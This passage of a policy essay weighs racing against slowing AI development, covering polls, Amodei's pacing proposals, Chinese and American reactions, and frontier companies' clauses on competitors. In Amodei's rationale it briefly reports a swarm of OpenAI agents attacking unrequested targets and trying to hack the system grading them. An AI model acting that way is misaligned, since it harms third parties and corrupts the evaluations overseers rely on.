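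All these questions are about regulation, which mostly means rules for companies at home. Dealing with a Chinese hacking model would fall largely to spies, testers and network defenders. A person could distrust Congress to regulate chatbots but trust the NSA to spot a foreign threat, or the reverse.

Two polls did mention China. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI, while 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Those voters had to choose between the two, but respondents to a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC rated each goal separately. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about 8 in 10 US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to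 keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

Most American voters would therefore probably support a president who slowed AI down, at least until a Chinese model caused damage. The polls also suggest that Washington would have trouble getting people to act on a warning about AI, especially abroad. In 14 of the countries Pew surveyed, including most of the European ones, people broadly distrusted the United States to regulate AI. Leaders there might find it hard to justify an expensive precaution that rested on secret American evidence.

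None of this shows whether people expect their government to cope with a rival's AI. To find out, a pollster would have to describe a case, such as a Chinese company secretly building a model that can shut down power grids, and ask whether the government would discover it in time, though respondents could still only guess.

### The argument for racing

An AI company that slows down leaves its government to deal with any rival that doesn't. Many people in the industry think this is a reason to go faster. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, bought in The Washington Post the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Wang used it to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War." Two months later he co-wrote the paper that proposed MAIM.

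The argument for racing has four premises:

1. If the home companies slow down, a rival will get to dangerous capabilities first.
2. A rival's lead would be a grave danger.
3. The government could not cope with that danger.
4. A home company that stayed ahead would make the country safer.

Several writers doubt that China would take the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China and that its advantage is growing. *America First*, an essay about whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model. Government testers, however, have estimated that the best Chinese models are only about four to eight months behind American ones, so the American advantage in chips has not produced a long lead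 in models. Still, a company can follow the leader closely, partly by copying it, without being able to overtake it.

The danger of a Chinese lead depends on what China could do with it. Astral Codex Ten separates computing power, models and applications, and notes that applications could eventually include manufacturing and weapons. A country with the best model would still need time to build the factories and drones, and its rivals could see it doing so. A lead in hacking would be useful much sooner, because the model does most of the hacking itself. A rival can also do serious harm without having the best model. If a model four months behind the best can break into a power company, the existence of a better one doesn't protect the company.

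Only the claim that the government couldn't cope is directly about the state. The response to Mythos gives it some support, since officials acted quickly in June but on a thin assessment, and could have done little about a Chinese model. The claim that a domestic lead makes the country safer also depends on the government, because a lead only provides time that somebody has to use. The country had about four months' warning of GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview, but in November most of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed in open-source software still had no known patch. Companies can do some of the defensive work themselves, as Anthropic and its partners did, but a country with a weaker government gains less from its companies being ahead.

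### When a weak government is a reason to slow down

When a domestic company moves fast, rivals also have advanced AI to steal or copy sooner. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If the government can't protect model weights or stop distillation, this is a reason for American companies to go more slowly.

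A lot depends on what the government does with the time, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the government needs nine months to prepare and that a rival can copy a home company's capability in seven months. The home company has the capability today if it works at full speed, or in six months if it slows down. The rival may then still depend on copying, or it may build the capability itself ten months from now.

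| Home company | Rival | Rival has the capability in | Exposure if the government waits for the home company to get there | Exposure if the government starts today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | copies it | month 7 | 2 months | 2 months |
| Six months slower | copies it | month 13 | 2 months | none |
| Six months slower | builds its own | month 10 | 5 months | none |

If the government starts preparing today, the slowdown helps whether the rival copies the capability or builds its own. If the government waits until it sees the capability at home, the slowdown doesn't help when the rival copies, and it does harm when the rival builds its own because the government's warning shrinks from seven months to four. So a company considering a slowdown should care less about the government's general competence than about whether it will use the extra months.

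Officials can hire testers, write plans and replace old equipment before a dangerous model exists, but they may need the model itself to find the particular flaws it would exploit.

Racing may also make the rival go faster. *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay by the physicist Max Tegmark, argues that if the West races to build AGI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. On this view, the first premise is partly self-fulfilling. The argument is weaker where Chinese companies have their own reasons to hurry, such as the chance to sell a good coding model.

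### What Amodei asks of governments

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has tried to find a position between racing and stopping. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

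Amodei proposed three steps, and governments have a part in each. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify compliance.

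Amodei also wants the US government to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes the passage in which he connects these measures to the slowdown. He says that how much American companies can slow down would be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, because if they slowed more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

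This condition makes the plan depend heavily on the government. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on safety. But in his November essay he put the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and government testers have measured less. Even a 12-month lead would only just cover one extra year. The government would have to secure the remaining time by widening the lead or persuading China to slow down too. Amodei believes the measures against China could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. But chip controls take a year or more to have much effect, and he thinks the dangerous swarm could arrive sooner than that.

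American companies' lead over China is also the government's warning time. If the companies are seven months ahead and slow down by five months while China keeps its pace, Washington has two months between seeing a capability at home and facing it abroad. Amodei's plan would use those five months to make models safe, but officials need the same months to repair networks. Evaluators inside the companies could ease this problem by telling the government what was coming, so that it could start repairs before a model was finished.

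In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of the frontier itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the first of two newsletter posts on the essay, reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build the next one. The government could also block a company from training a model, even one meant only for internal use, if the model's safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. In the second post, Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei wants a defined procedure for such decisions, which is understandable given that he received the Commerce Department's letter in June.

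So Amodei would give the government much more power over companies like his, although he thinks it moves slowly. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. These views may be compatible because laws can set rules in advance. A waiting period written into law applies to every new model, without any official having to notice anything or decide quickly.

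Anthropic has also taken some steps by itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into more capable ones. It delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 further technical staff to safety and security work. Six weeks is a long delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is short compared with the lead over China. Anthropic can therefore wait that long without trusting the government very much, though a year-long slowdown would require more trust.

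### Why he rejects a halt

Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In an earlier statement comparing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

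A week later he sounded more open to a pause if China joined it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports a post of 6 December in which he called the chances of China joining "very low" but added that "we should try". He thought it more realistic that democracies would constrain China with export and security controls, while China would limit its own AI because it threatened the Communist Party.

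His objection to unchecked speed doesn't depend on China. If American companies lose control of their own systems, staying ahead of a rival will not have helped. He also thinks extra time would be more useful now than in 2023, when people first called for a pause. The models of that year were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers could have learned little from studying them for longer. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine.

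### Beijing's reply

China's foreign ministry rejected the September essay within two days. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Stan reports that China's commerce ministry also condemned the essay, but the Associated Press links that ministry's remarks to the American accusations about distillation made a few days earlier.

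Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed to a contradiction in the plan. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying that Amodei admits pacing will require China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it. The newspaper had already condemned the essay, but Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society in New York, raised the same difficulty. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

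Amodei could answer that countries can cooperate on one thing while competing on another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited their weapons. But those limits applied to both sides, whereas Amodei offers to slow American companies only by as much as they are ahead, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. A Chinese official who feared an American lead as much as Amodei fears a Chinese one could not accept that, and would have much the same reasons for racing as the Americans.

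Beijing's position may change. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, suggests that the refusal reflects the rivalry more than a settled view. He thinks China could reconsider as its companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Eleven days after Guo's remarks, the two governments agreed on a hotline, which shows that China will at least discuss accidents.

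### The replies at home

Trump objected that slowing down would help China. The day after the essay appeared, he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Opponents of AI regulation had made the same argument for years. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in one essay that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance.

Amodei's limit on the slowdown is meant to prevent this, but applying it requires knowing how large the lead is. Estimates of the lead over a single Chinese model have differed by six months, depending on who chose the tests. Suppose officials believed the lead was eight months and let companies slow down by six, when it was really four. China would end up two months ahead, and Washington might not find out until a Chinese company released its next model. A government that can't measure the gap well would have to allow a much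 shorter slowdown to be safe.

Other critics object to Amodei setting the terms at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Shultz thinks a technology company's founder shouldn't be making foreign policy, and complains that Amodei offered no evidence that Chinese developers care less about losing control of their systems. He also thinks the distillation Amodei describes is a commercial worry presented as a security threat. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

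Anthropic does stand to gain from what Amodei proposes. He wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to train open-weight models, which are Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that a company's valuation rises when people see it as "strategic infrastructure". These interests are a reason for someone else to check Anthropic's claims about China. But they can't explain everything Amodei proposes, since a company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to ask Congress for an agency that could stop it from training its next model.

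Anton Leicht, also at Carnegie, doubts that the American government will do its part. It would have to decide that slowing down was desirable, remove the legal obstacles to companies coordinating, bind the companies that refused to take part, and eventually bring in other countries. He wrote in September that Trump was not interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. He added that the president might be able to use competition law to stop companies from coordinating. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a bill, but Trump would still have to sign it.

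### What companies plan to do about a dangerous competitor

The largest American AI companies publish safety frameworks describing the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some also address the possibility of a less careful competitor, and these show how little the companies rely on a government to deal with one.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others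 in the field adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 had a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry needed to do. In the new version, Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

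The reasoning about added risk is sound in some cases. If an American model could build only the same attacks as GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, an attacker would gain little from getting past the American model's safeguards. But the reasoning fails when a model is much stronger than the competitor's. Mythos 5 is far better than GLM-5.3 at turning flaws into working attacks, so relaxing its safeguards because of the Chinese model would give attackers much more capability than they already have. Clauses like these can also gradually weaken standards. If one company relaxes its rules because of a Chinese model, a second may relax its own because of the first, even if each stays slightly stricter than the company it is reacting to.

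None of these clauses depends on what a government has done about the competitor. A company could promise to keep its safeguards in place until CAISI had tested the foreign model and confirmed that it was dangerous. That would give officials a say and make it harder to use a competitor as an excuse. CAISI took 34 days to assess GLM-5.3, and most companies could wait that long. As written, the clauses leave the judgement to the companies, and Anthropic's 2025 version gave the government no role except to be lobbied afterwards.

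The two leading American AI companies now differ on how much they want the government to do. On the day Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress for an agency with the power to stop training runs, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. According to Parekh, the essay gives the government no role in enforcing those limits.

Anthropic has so far not used GLM-5.3 as a reason to loosen its rules. More than three months after the Chinese model came out, Anthropic paused the general release of its own new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that block misuse. The pause does not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, and defending against those is up to governments and the people who run the networks.
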